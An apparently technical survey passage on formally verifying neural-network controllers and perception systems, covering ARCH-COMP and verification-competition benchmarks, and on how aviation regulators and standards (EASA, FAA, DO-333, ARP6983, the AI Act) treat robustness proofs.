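Closed-loop verification covers a sequence of decisions. The verifier starts from a set of possible states and bounds the controller's output for all of them. It then computes every state the vehicle could be in at the next decision and repeats from there. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly comparison of tools for this task, in which four tools were tested on 12 control problems.

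One of the problems uses VerticalCAS, a related system that advises a pilot to climb or descend. It consists of nine networks, one for each previous advisory, each with three inputs and five hidden layers of 20 neurons. At the start, the other aircraft is 129 to 133 feet below, and the pilot's own aircraft is descending towards it. The two altitudes must differ by more than 100 feet at each of the next ten seconds. An advisory leaves the pilot some choice of acceleration, so the tools modelled the pilot as always picking either the middle value or the one that brings the aircraft closest together.

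| Initial descent, feet per second | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved | proved |
| 22.5 | proved | violated |
| 25.5 | violated | violated |
| 28.5 | violated | violated |

Two of the tools, CORA and CROWN-Reach, gave the same results in all eight cases and took less than half a second for each. A hand calculation shows why the columns differ at 22.5 feet per second. Suppose the networks call for an upward acceleration of between g/4 and g/3 from the first second on. At g/4, an altitude difference of 129 feet shrinks to 110.5, 100.1 and then 97.7 feet. At the midpoint of that range, it shrinks to 102.8 feet and then grows again.

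These proofs do not show that the aircraft avoid each other either. A near mid-air collision also requires a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet. The aircraft start 25 seconds away from losing horizontal separation, and the check ends 15 seconds before that moment. For the same reason, the violations in the table are not near mid-air collisions.

The tools also checked only two of the pilot's possible acceleration sequences, although the original requirement covers all of them. With three choices per second, there are up to 59,049 sequences in ten seconds. The "worst" rule picks the worst acceleration at each second, but a different choice might lead to a different advisory and a worse outcome later.

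### How errors build up over time

Bounds that are slightly loose for one decision can become useless after fifty decisions. Suppose a vehicle is at distance x from a line, and the controller corrects this by −x/2, which halves the distance at each step. If x lies between −1 and 1, the correction lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A verifier that adds these two ranges as if they were independent gets −1.5 to 1.5 for the next step. After ten steps, its range is 58 times as wide as at the start, while the true range is about a thousandth of its original width.

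Closed-loop tools therefore track how the correction depends on x. CROWN-Reach, which extends α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds on the controller's output and combines them with polynomial approximations of the vehicle's motion, so x and −x/2 partly cancel. Some error remains at every step and carries over into the next.

The table shows which problems three of the tools could prove and how long they took. "Smaller set" means the proof covers only some of the required starting states.

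| System | Decisions covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | smaller set |
| Robot, ordinary training | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Robot, robust training | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 500 | smaller set | not proved | no result |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 | not proved | no result | smaller set |

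The controllers have at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, which makes them much smaller than many networks that verifiers can handle in isolation. They are hard to verify because each controller runs repeatedly and the analysis must also account for the physics of the system it controls. The quadrotor has 12 state variables, and CROWN-Reach had to divide its starting states into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach's proof for the quadrotor covers ranges a hundredth as wide as required in each of six variables, or a trillionth of the required volume.

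In the docking problem, the spacecraft's permitted speed depends on its distance from the target. Simulations suggest that the controller works, but the set of states CORA computes grows too large to confirm this. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. No tool has solved the full problem, and the returning tools produced essentially the same results as in 2025.

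Training affects verification here, as it does for image classifiers. The two robot controllers have the same size and the same task of reaching a goal without hitting an obstacle. One was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times as fast as the other.

The verification result can also depend on how a tool models time. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the controller reacts continuously, whereas the problems specify decisions at fixed intervals. For a single pendulum, immrax found a violation of the requirement, while the other three tools proved that it was met.

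### Proving stability in a single step

Another approach keeps errors from accumulating. The engineer looks for an energy-like function V of the state, and a verifier proves that V falls at every step until it drops below a chosen limit. If V falls by at least a fixed amount each time, V must eventually reach that limit. The proof concerns only one step, but it has to cover a large region of states.

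The stability benchmark on which only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck found proofs uses a small ReLU network to approximate the physics of a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, so the proofs don't cover the real equations of motion. Another benchmark applies a similar idea to nine common control tasks and covers the entire bounded state space. Three tools proved six of its 12 properties and found counterexamples to the other six.

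### An easy property for a car

Adaptive cruise control looks like the greatest success in the table, and immrax proved its safety requirement too. The controller has five layers of 20 neurons. For five seconds after the car ahead brakes suddenly, the distance between the cars must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the following car travels in 1.4 seconds.

However, a car that held its speed would also pass, because in the worst case the gap would shrink from 79 metres to about 67, and the required distance is about 52. The proof therefore shows that the controller does not accelerate dangerously, but not that it brakes well.

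The 2026 verification competition had a separate cruise-control benchmark of 50 questions. It credited α,β-CROWN with 34 proofs, and Vibecheck and PyRAT with 17 counterexamples each. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, the competition counted at least one question as both proved and violated, probably because of its tolerance for borderline counterexamples.

### Turning light, weather and camera motion into a perturbation set

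A controller that uses a camera may have thousands of inputs, and an ℓ∞ ball around an image contains mostly pictures that no camera would take. Physical changes are often simpler. If the light changes, a rough approximation is that every pixel x_i becomes x_i + b, with the same b everywhere. The verifier can then treat b as the only input and add a layer that computes the pixels from it. For thin, even fog, each pixel becomes

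t·x_i + (1 − t)·a,

where t is the share of light that gets through and a is the brightness of the fog. Here t is the only input.

With fewer inputs, the bounds can also be tighter. If both inputs of the first example network change by the same amount b, the two neurons receive 2b and 0. For b between −1 and 1, interval propagation gives the exact margin of 0.5, compared with −1.5 for the full square. The verifier has to merge the added layer with the network's first layer, because otherwise it treats the two inputs as independent again.

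In 2024, Yizhak Elboher and colleagues applied perturbations of this kind to an image classifier that Airbus was developing for taxiing. They tested noise, brightness, contrast and some combinations. The classifier was considerably more vulnerable to noise, which changes each pixel independently, than to brightness or contrast. They also avoided nearly 60% of the verification runs by reusing earlier results. For instance, if the classifier is robust to a large change in brightness, it is also robust to every smaller one.

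Camera motion is harder to describe with a formula. The MetaRoom benchmark uses indoor scenes scanned as dense point clouds, from which the image at any camera position can be calculated. For a small range of movement, it records the lowest and highest value of each pixel and gives the verifier the resulting box. The box ignores how pixel values change together as the camera moves. A pixel next to a sharp edge may also jump from dark to bright after a very slight movement, which makes the box wide. This may be one reason the benchmark covers only very small movements.

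### A generator in place of the camera

For conditions without a simple formula, researchers can train a generative network to produce the images. Sydney Katz and colleagues did this in 2021 for a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft. Their generator's inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The generator and controller together form one network with four inputs instead of one per pixel. They proved that, for every image the generator can produce, the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre.

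The competition's version of the network has about 203,000 parameters. The tools check whether its steering output stays within a margin of a simple linear formula. It does in 59 of 60 cases, and nine tools settled all 60, one of them by sampling. An engineer can then use the linear formulas in a closed-loop analysis, but the 59 proofs alone do not show that the aircraft stays on the taxiway. Neither proof covers snow or a second aircraft if the generator never produces them.

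A related benchmark uses generated pictures of a vehicle ahead. One part of the network draws the vehicle at a given distance, and another part estimates the distance from the picture. The tools check whether the estimate stays close to the given distance. Of 21 cases, the best tools proved 8 and found counterexamples to 12. A counterexample does not show which part caused the error, and an error in the drawing would not indicate how a real camera system performs.

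### Finding the runway

During a landing, a runway detector outputs a box around the runway, not a class, so its robustness can't be verified by checking that the predicted class stays the same. Engineers commonly measure the quality of a box by intersection over union, the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. In 2024, Noémie Cohen and colleagues, several of them at Airbus, published a way to bound this ratio and tested it on runway detection.

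Suppose the true box measures 10 by 10, and the verifier has proved that each edge of the predicted box is at most 1 away from the true edge. The smallest possible overlap is 64 and the largest possible total area covered by the two boxes is 144, and dividing them gives a lower bound of 0.44 on the ratio. But no single predicted box produces both extremes, and the worst one, which measures 8 by 8, has a ratio of 0.64. If the required ratio is 0.5, only the exact value of 0.64 is high enough to verify the prediction. The improved method of Cohen and colleagues avoids this looseness in the final step, although the ranges for the edges still come from ordinary bound propagation.

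Networks that take full-size camera images remain difficult to verify. A competition benchmark from Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, uses a network with 1.8 million parameters and about 1.2 million inputs, enough for a colour image of 640 × 640 pixels. Four tools found counterexamples to all six properties in the benchmark, so it does not test whether tools can prove that a property holds.

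### Predicting when a component will wear out

ForMuLA, a 2023 report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace, examines how formal methods could support the development of machine-learning systems. EASA describes the report's main subject as the stability of the learning algorithm and of the trained model. The practical example is a network that estimates the remaining useful life of an aircraft component, such as a bearing or a pump, from sensor readings.

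Collins also contributed a benchmark on this application to the verification competition. It contains three convolutional networks with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs, which are readings from several sensors over a period of time. The engineers check three kinds of property:

- Robustness means that the estimate stays nearly the same when 2 to 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%.
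- Monotonicity means that the estimate moves in the expected direction when readings shift by 5% to 20%. More signs of wear, for example, should not lengthen the estimated life.
- An if-then property requires the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges.

Seven tools settled all 62 questions, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. The results cover less than the names of the properties suggest, because sixteen inputs are at most 4% of the total and both robustness and monotonicity apply only around selected readings from the test data. This local monotonicity compares the estimate for shifted readings with the estimate for the original ones. If the estimate is 100 hours originally, 80 after a 10% shift and 90 after a 15% shift, the property holds because both later estimates are below 100, even though the estimate rises from 80 to 90 as the wear gets worse.

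A network can also satisfy all three properties and still be inaccurate. One that always overestimated a bearing's life by 200 hours could pass every robustness and monotonicity test. Only the if-then properties might reveal the error, provided their ranges were narrow enough.

Networks trained without regard to monotonicity can violate it badly. A new competition benchmark has 50 problems that, judging by its name, concern the monotonicity of 31 ACAS Xu networks, and the best tools found a counterexample in all 50.

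### Physical limits in a power grid

Grid operators repeatedly decide how much each generator should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost. This optimisation problem, called AC optimal power flow, takes time to solve, so researchers train networks to predict the solution from the current loads. Following a prediction that looks accurate may still overload a line.

The competition's benchmark has nine networks with 4,000 to 680,000 parameters and 22 to 402 inputs. Each load counts twice, with an active and a reactive part, so the grids have between 11 and 201 loads. The verifier starts from a set of loads with a known solution, lets the loads vary around it, and checks four kinds of limit:

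- Power flowing into and out of each point of the grid must balance.
- No line may carry more than its thermal limit.
- Each generator must stay within its range of output.
- The voltage at each point must stay within its limits.

The designers added a second component to each network to calculate how far the prediction breaks these limits. This component is more complicated than the network. In a simple model of a line, for instance, the power transmitted is V1·V2·sin(δ)/X, where V1 and V2 are the voltages at the ends, δ is the difference between their phase angles and X is the line's reactance, so the verifier has to bound both products and sines. A prediction cannot meet some limits exactly, so the proof shows only that the worst violation stays below a set tolerance.

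With ten minutes per property, α,β-CROWN proved 62 of 69 properties, found counterexamples to 6 and left one open. NeuralSAT proved 45, PyRAT 34 and SuperSimple 17, although PyRAT had proved as many properties as α,β-CROWN on ACAS Xu.

The six counterexamples are the most useful practical result. The designers had chosen the range of loads and the tolerance so that a simple gradient attack would find no violation, which means an engineer who relied on that attack would have missed all six.

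The calculation is meant to find a cheap solution, but the proofs do not show that the predicted solution is cheap. The benchmark's designers also acknowledge that their load changes do not exactly follow physical laws. In a real grid, many loads rise together on a hot afternoon, and the change may be far larger than the small, independent variations in the benchmark.

### What a case study can show

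A successful case study shows that one method can prove one property of one network. It also gives engineers an example of how to specify the property, and the counterexamples can reveal faults that testing missed. Engineers cannot use it to estimate how likely the method is to succeed on their own network, because nobody knows how many attempts failed.

Some failed verification attempts probably go unpublished, although nobody has counted them. A timeout neither proves nor disproves the property, so it makes for an unconvincing paper. A company has little reason to publish a counterexample found in its own product. It can retrain the network or narrow the range of inputs until the proof succeeds, then report only the final version.

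Simplified benchmarks also hide some difficulties. One competition benchmark is based on networks used inside computer systems, including some that speed up database searches. The original design chooses among several small networks, a step that verifiers handle badly, so the researchers trained a single larger network for the benchmark. They disclose this, but the proofs apply to a system that nobody uses in that form.

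Competitions publish failures more reliably, since the organisers list every unsolved question and the docking problem has stayed in the set. But they still depend on the problems people propose, and the same few keep returning. ACAS Xu has served as a test for verifiers since 2017, and EASA chose a drone version of it as one of three test cases for MLEAP, a later research project. A company could add to this evidence by announcing the properties and time limits before running the verifier, and then reporting every result.

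## What regulators and standards ask for, and whether certificates supply it

Researchers often say that engineers must prove a neural network robust before using it where a failure could kill people. The argument is that regulators rely on tracing ordinary aircraft code to written requirements because testing cannot show that failures are rare enough, and that nobody can trace learned weights this way.

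### Why testing and tracing fall short

For large aeroplanes, European and US guidance sets a target for each kind of failure. A failure that could destroy the aircraft should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. If failures occur at random at a constant rate, showing this with 95% confidence takes about three billion flight hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 342 years for a fleet of a thousand.

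Ricky Butler and George Finelli set out this difficulty in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also rejected the common remedy of running several separately written programs and comparing their outputs. Multiplying the programs' failure rates is valid only if the programs fail independently, and demonstrating that would take about as much testing as measuring the reliability directly. In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if the only evidence is that a system has run for t hours without failure, it has only about an even chance of running another t hours without one.

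Regulators therefore ask for a strict software development process rather than a measured failure rate. How strict it must be depends on the software's design assurance level, from A (failure could be catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). Under DO-178C, the software standard that US and European regulators both accept, developers link every requirement to code and all code back to a requirement, which exposes code that no requirement calls for. They also check that their tests run every part of the code. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* calls this level of documentation and verification the foundation of software approval in aviation.

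*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, explains why the certification process does not work for neural networks. People cannot interpret individual weights, so they cannot link them to requirements. Measuring test coverage is also pointless, because every input exercises every neuron to some degree and a single test can reach 100%. Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* reported that SAE International and EUROCAE, which write many of the industry's standards, had already concluded that the existing ones were not adequate for approving AI in safety-critical systems.

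Proof restores only half of the tracing between requirements and weights. It can show that a network meets a written requirement across infinitely many inputs, but not that the network does nothing else. For example, a proof that a network never advises a turn towards another aircraft does not rule out other behaviour that no requirement calls for.

The billion-hour argument is also much weaker for less critical functions. The same guidance sets a target of about one failure in 100,000 hours for "major" failures, which correspond to level C. If that target applied to a network directly, 300,000 failure-free hours of testing would be enough, and a hundred aircraft flying continuously would log that many in about four months. At level D, 3,000 hours would be enough. Regulators are so far considering machine learning only at levels C and below, where testing is still feasible.

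### What EASA and the FAA ask for

EASA has developed its position in a series of concept papers. It already applies them to individual projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for novel designs. An early draft from 2021 told applicants to analyse the robustness, or stability, of the trained model. In *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, Brat matched the draft's objectives with tools from NASA. For robustness, he listed a statistical tool that had tested a taxiing network on noisy data, and suggested using formal methods to generate adversarial inputs. For checking a network against its requirements, he listed Prophecy, which infers rules of the form "if the input meets one condition, the output meets another" and then tries to prove them.

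Later versions still allow both approaches. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants typically combine extensive testing with theoretical analyses such as robustness guarantees, and EASA is exploring formal methods as an acceptable way to meet its objectives. Formal methods would then be allowed but not required, and even their acceptance is not settled. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools and methods applicants should use.

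EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on the second concept paper. AVweb reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March, that EASA had not yet published its responses, and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

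In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says its framework includes verifying performance and robustness, and monitoring the system in service. The framework also limits how critical an AI system may be at first, and bans learning during operation. EASA (2026) gave a similar account in a paper to a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September. The paper lists robustness testing among the evidence EASA expects, and suggests asking applicants how they verified that a model generalises and is robust. A certificate could be part of the answer, but the paper does not mention formal proof.

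EASA (2026) released the third concept paper in June as a proposal, open for comment until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human intervention. EASA's announcement doesn't mention proof either.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works from individual applications instead of writing general rules first. In meetings with industry, it described six characteristics for which it expects applicants to set requirements and supply evidence. One is sensitivity, the change in a network's output when its input changes. A robustness certificate guarantees a limit on this change. The other characteristics include expected error and the completeness of the data, for which a certificate provides very little evidence.

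SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), limit the first issue to networks that learn from labelled data before deployment, and to level C and below. They equate safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and an accepted level of error, and do not mention proof. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then planned to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists a draft, now due on 31 December 2026.

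The FAA complains that this draft emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished product. Proofs about the finished network would help address this.

### Standards for proofs and verifiers

Aviation has accepted proofs about conventional software for years. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, allows formal analysis to replace some reviews and tests. The method must be sound, and the developer must justify its assumptions. Some tests must still run on the target computer. In 2009, Jean Souyris and colleagues described how Airbus had replaced some unit tests of A380 software with proofs.

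Read literally, the soundness condition excludes randomized smoothing, which allows a small chance that a certificate is wrong. It is also a problem for verifiers that ignore rounding. A larger problem is that DO-333 assumes there is already a requirement to prove. It is easy to write a requirement such as "The class stays the same when every pixel changes by up to 2/255", but someone has to explain why the aircraft needs it.

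DO-330 covers the tools that developers use. Its requirements are lighter for a verifier than for a compiler or code generator, because a verifier can miss an error in the aircraft's software but cannot introduce one. A verifier usually falls into the lowest of five qualification levels, or one level higher if its proofs replace other checks on level A or B software. At the lowest level, the user has to show that the tool does what the user needs, but does not need its development records, which research tools rarely have.

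A tool needs no qualification if someone verifies its output. EASA states the same principle for AI-based tools. A verifier that writes out its proofs could therefore remain unqualified if a small, qualified program checks each one.

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, deals specifically with proving the robustness of neural networks. It explains how to state properties, such as stability over a region of inputs, and how to choose and apply a formal method. It is voluntary, and it does not set a perturbation size that a network must withstand or a share of inputs on which it must be robust.

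### The AI Act and the standard for cars

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It names adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate, and lists prevention, detection and response as possible measures. It mentions redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as a way to make systems robust against faults, but it doesn't mention formal proof of robustness.

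The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws. Aircraft are handled separately because Article 108 of the AI Act amends the EU's basic aviation law and leaves the details to aviation rules. EASA responded to this with NPA 2025-07.

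ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) supplements the existing safety standards for cars. It requires manufacturers to define safety requirements for the AI component and to argue, with supporting evidence, that the component meets them. Manufacturers choose their own methods and may use proofs as evidence.

| Document | Status in October 2026 | Role of proof |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept papers | Guidance; third issue proposed | Possible method, still under exploration |
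| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules | Not mentioned in EASA's summaries |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft | Not mentioned in the committee's slides |
| DO-333 | Published 2011 | Accepted for conventional software |
| DO-330 | Published 2011 | Sets conditions for the verifier as a tool |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published 2023, voluntary | Explains how to prove robustness |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Not mentioned |
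| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published 2024, voluntary | One possible kind of evidence |

### The approval that EASA expected in early 2026

An approval would test the claim better than any document. The leading candidate was PilotEye, a camera system from the Swiss company Daedalean that warns pilots of small aircraft about other traffic, including gliders and birds that carry no transmitter. Daedalean's partner Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021, and EASA reviewed the project at the same time, according to Future Transport-News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*.

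The expected certification date for PilotEye kept slipping. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave early 2025. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight* (2025) gave the end of 2025 for PilotEye and a helicopter version, both at level C. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* quotes Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, as saying that a traffic-detection system might receive approval early in 2026. He did not name the system, but the description fits PilotEye.

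There is no public sign that the approval came. AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* (October 2025) reports that the system had passed two of four audits and that no safety-critical AI had yet been approved in civil aviation. It also reports that Destinus, a maker of unmanned aircraft, was taking over Daedalean. EASA's September 2026 conference paper lists the agency's recent work on AI without mentioning an approved product. An approval might have gone unannounced, though the company had promoted PilotEye for years as a likely world first.

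The published accounts of the evidence mention audits, flight data, a network that stays fixed after training, and safety assessment in service, but not a robustness proof. This omission does not show that the regulators would have approved the system without a proof, and nothing suggests that the lack of one caused the delay.

Collins Aerospace developed a neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing a calculation that takes more computing power. Collins chose this function because it is only level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, details of the training data and process, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA agreed in writing that evidence of this kind could show compliance. The evidence they list does not include formal proof, although Collins had studied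 formal methods with EASA in the ForMuLA project.

The agreement covers how to show compliance and does not approve a finished product. Darren Cofer, one of the three people who describe it, works for Collins. Still, the agreement shows that a regulator was willing to proceed without a robustness proof when a wrong answer would do little harm.

### Small pixel changes are seldom the main hazard

Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that few real attackers need to keep their changes too small to notice. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over. Wind can also knock it over, so the car has to cope with a missing sign anyway. An ε-ball around a photograph of the sign doesn't include images in which the sign is covered or knocked over.

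Supporters of certificates can reply that a perturbation set can also describe physical changes, such as fog or sensor error. Small changes are also related to ordinary noise. In 2019, Nic Ford, Gilmer and others argued that a classifier that makes errors in random noise must usually also make errors close to the clean image. Poor results on small changes can therefore indicate a broader weakness.

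These replies answer the objection well for a network that reads a few sensors. The objection is still serious for networks that read camera images, because the most dangerous images may be ones nobody knows how to describe in a formula.

### Certified points do not add up to an operating domain

Certificates around sampled points have the same statistical limit as tests. If a team draws 1,000 images at random from a system's operating conditions and proves the network robust around every one, it can be 95% confident that the proof would succeed for at least 99.7% of further images from the same conditions. At ten images a second, there could still be an image without a proof every 33 seconds on average. Showing with the same confidence that at most one image in a billion lacks a proof would take about three billion proofs without a failure.

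The 1,000 images must also be independent, which successive video frames are not. Brat warns that when neighbouring frames end up in both the training and the test data, developers greatly overestimate accuracy. He adds that for tasks such as finding a runway, images in service may differ statistically from the test images.

A verifier can cover the whole input domain only when the network has few inputs. If each input runs from 0 to 1 and the verifier uses boxes 0.1 wide, five inputs need 100,000 boxes, and the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit would need 10^784. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, and the proofs about them cover entire ranges of distance, angle and speed. Those proofs are therefore closer to what a regulator needs than certified accuracy on test images.

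Certifying each input as it arrives avoids the sampling problem, but it shows only that a prediction is stable, not that it is right.

### Robustness against a stated change is not security

Andrew Cullen and colleagues made a related criticism in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025). They argue, among other points, that certificates can detect a possible attack but can't distinguish it from an ordinary input. Suppose an attacker can move an image by a distance of at most 0.5. If the image received has a certified radius of 0.6, no such attack can have changed its class. If the radius is 0.3, the image may be an attack or an unaltered photograph near the boundary between two classes.

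A system that rejected every image of the second kind would reject many undisturbed ones. In the best ImageNet result at radius 0.5, from Hedayatnia and colleagues, 26% of the undisturbed photographs were either misclassified or had too small a radius.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that users may take the word "guaranteed" to mean more than it does, and that practitioners lack clear criteria for comparing methods. Cullen and others had earlier shown that certificates can help an attacker. No adversarial example lies within the certified radius, so an attacker who knows the radius can skip that region when searching.

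Certificates can still be useful for security despite this criticism. If an attacker can shift a sensor reading by at most a known amount, a proof over that range rules out the attack. An engineer has to establish that limit from the hardware or the communication link, because an attacker may be able to exceed one that a researcher chose for convenience.

### Monitors and redundancy may do more

An engineer can put a simple monitor beside the network instead of proving much about the network itself. For a taxiing aircraft, conventional software could measure the distance from the centre line without using the network and apply the brakes if that distance exceeds a limit. The network's mistakes are dangerous only if the monitor also fails or reacts too late. The monitor can go through the usual approval process because it has readable code and requirements. ASTM F3269, an industry standard,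 describes this arrangement for aircraft.

This is often the better choice, but it requires a safe fallback and a check that is simpler than the task, which some systems lack. A taxiing aircraft can fall back on stopping, while one on final approach has fewer options. A monitor that noticed every aircraft PilotEye missed would itself have to be a traffic detector.

Using several networks has the weakness that Butler and Finelli described, which is that they may not fail independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written separately to the same specification, and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Networks trained on the same data seem to share this problem, since the six that Mao and colleagues compared tended to fail on the same images.

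### Where a certificate fits in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building such arguments about machine learning, treats testing and formal verification as two ways to check a trained model against its safety requirements. Consider a network that advises a drone how to avoid other aircraft:

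| Claim | Main evidence | What a certificate adds |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements cover the hazards | Hazard analysis, incident records | Nothing |
| The advice is good in normal operation | Simulation, flight tests | Proof that certain bad advice never occurs |
| Sensor errors do not cause dangerous advice | Sensor data, tests with added error | Proof over the stated error range |
| The drone's computer runs the same network | Conventional software checks | Nothing, unless the proof includes rounding |
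| The drone stays safe if the network fails | Monitor, fallback procedure | Possibly a signal for when to switch |

A robustness certificate fits naturally in the third row, where ε has a physical meaning. If the distance sensor may be wrong by up to 50 metres and the direction sensor by up to one degree, those two figures define the perturbation set. The verifier's bound only has to be tight enough to prove robustness over that set, and proving it over a larger set adds nothing to this claim.

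When the bound is too loose, the engineer loses evidence but can still limit how the system uses the network. In 2021, Mathieu Damour and colleagues proposed a hybrid design for ACAS Xu that keeps parts of the original table as a safety net. The aircraft uses the networks where a verifier can show that their advice agrees acceptably with the table, and the table elsewhere. A looser verifier means that more of the table has to stay on board, which reduces the memory savings but does not make the aircraft less safe.
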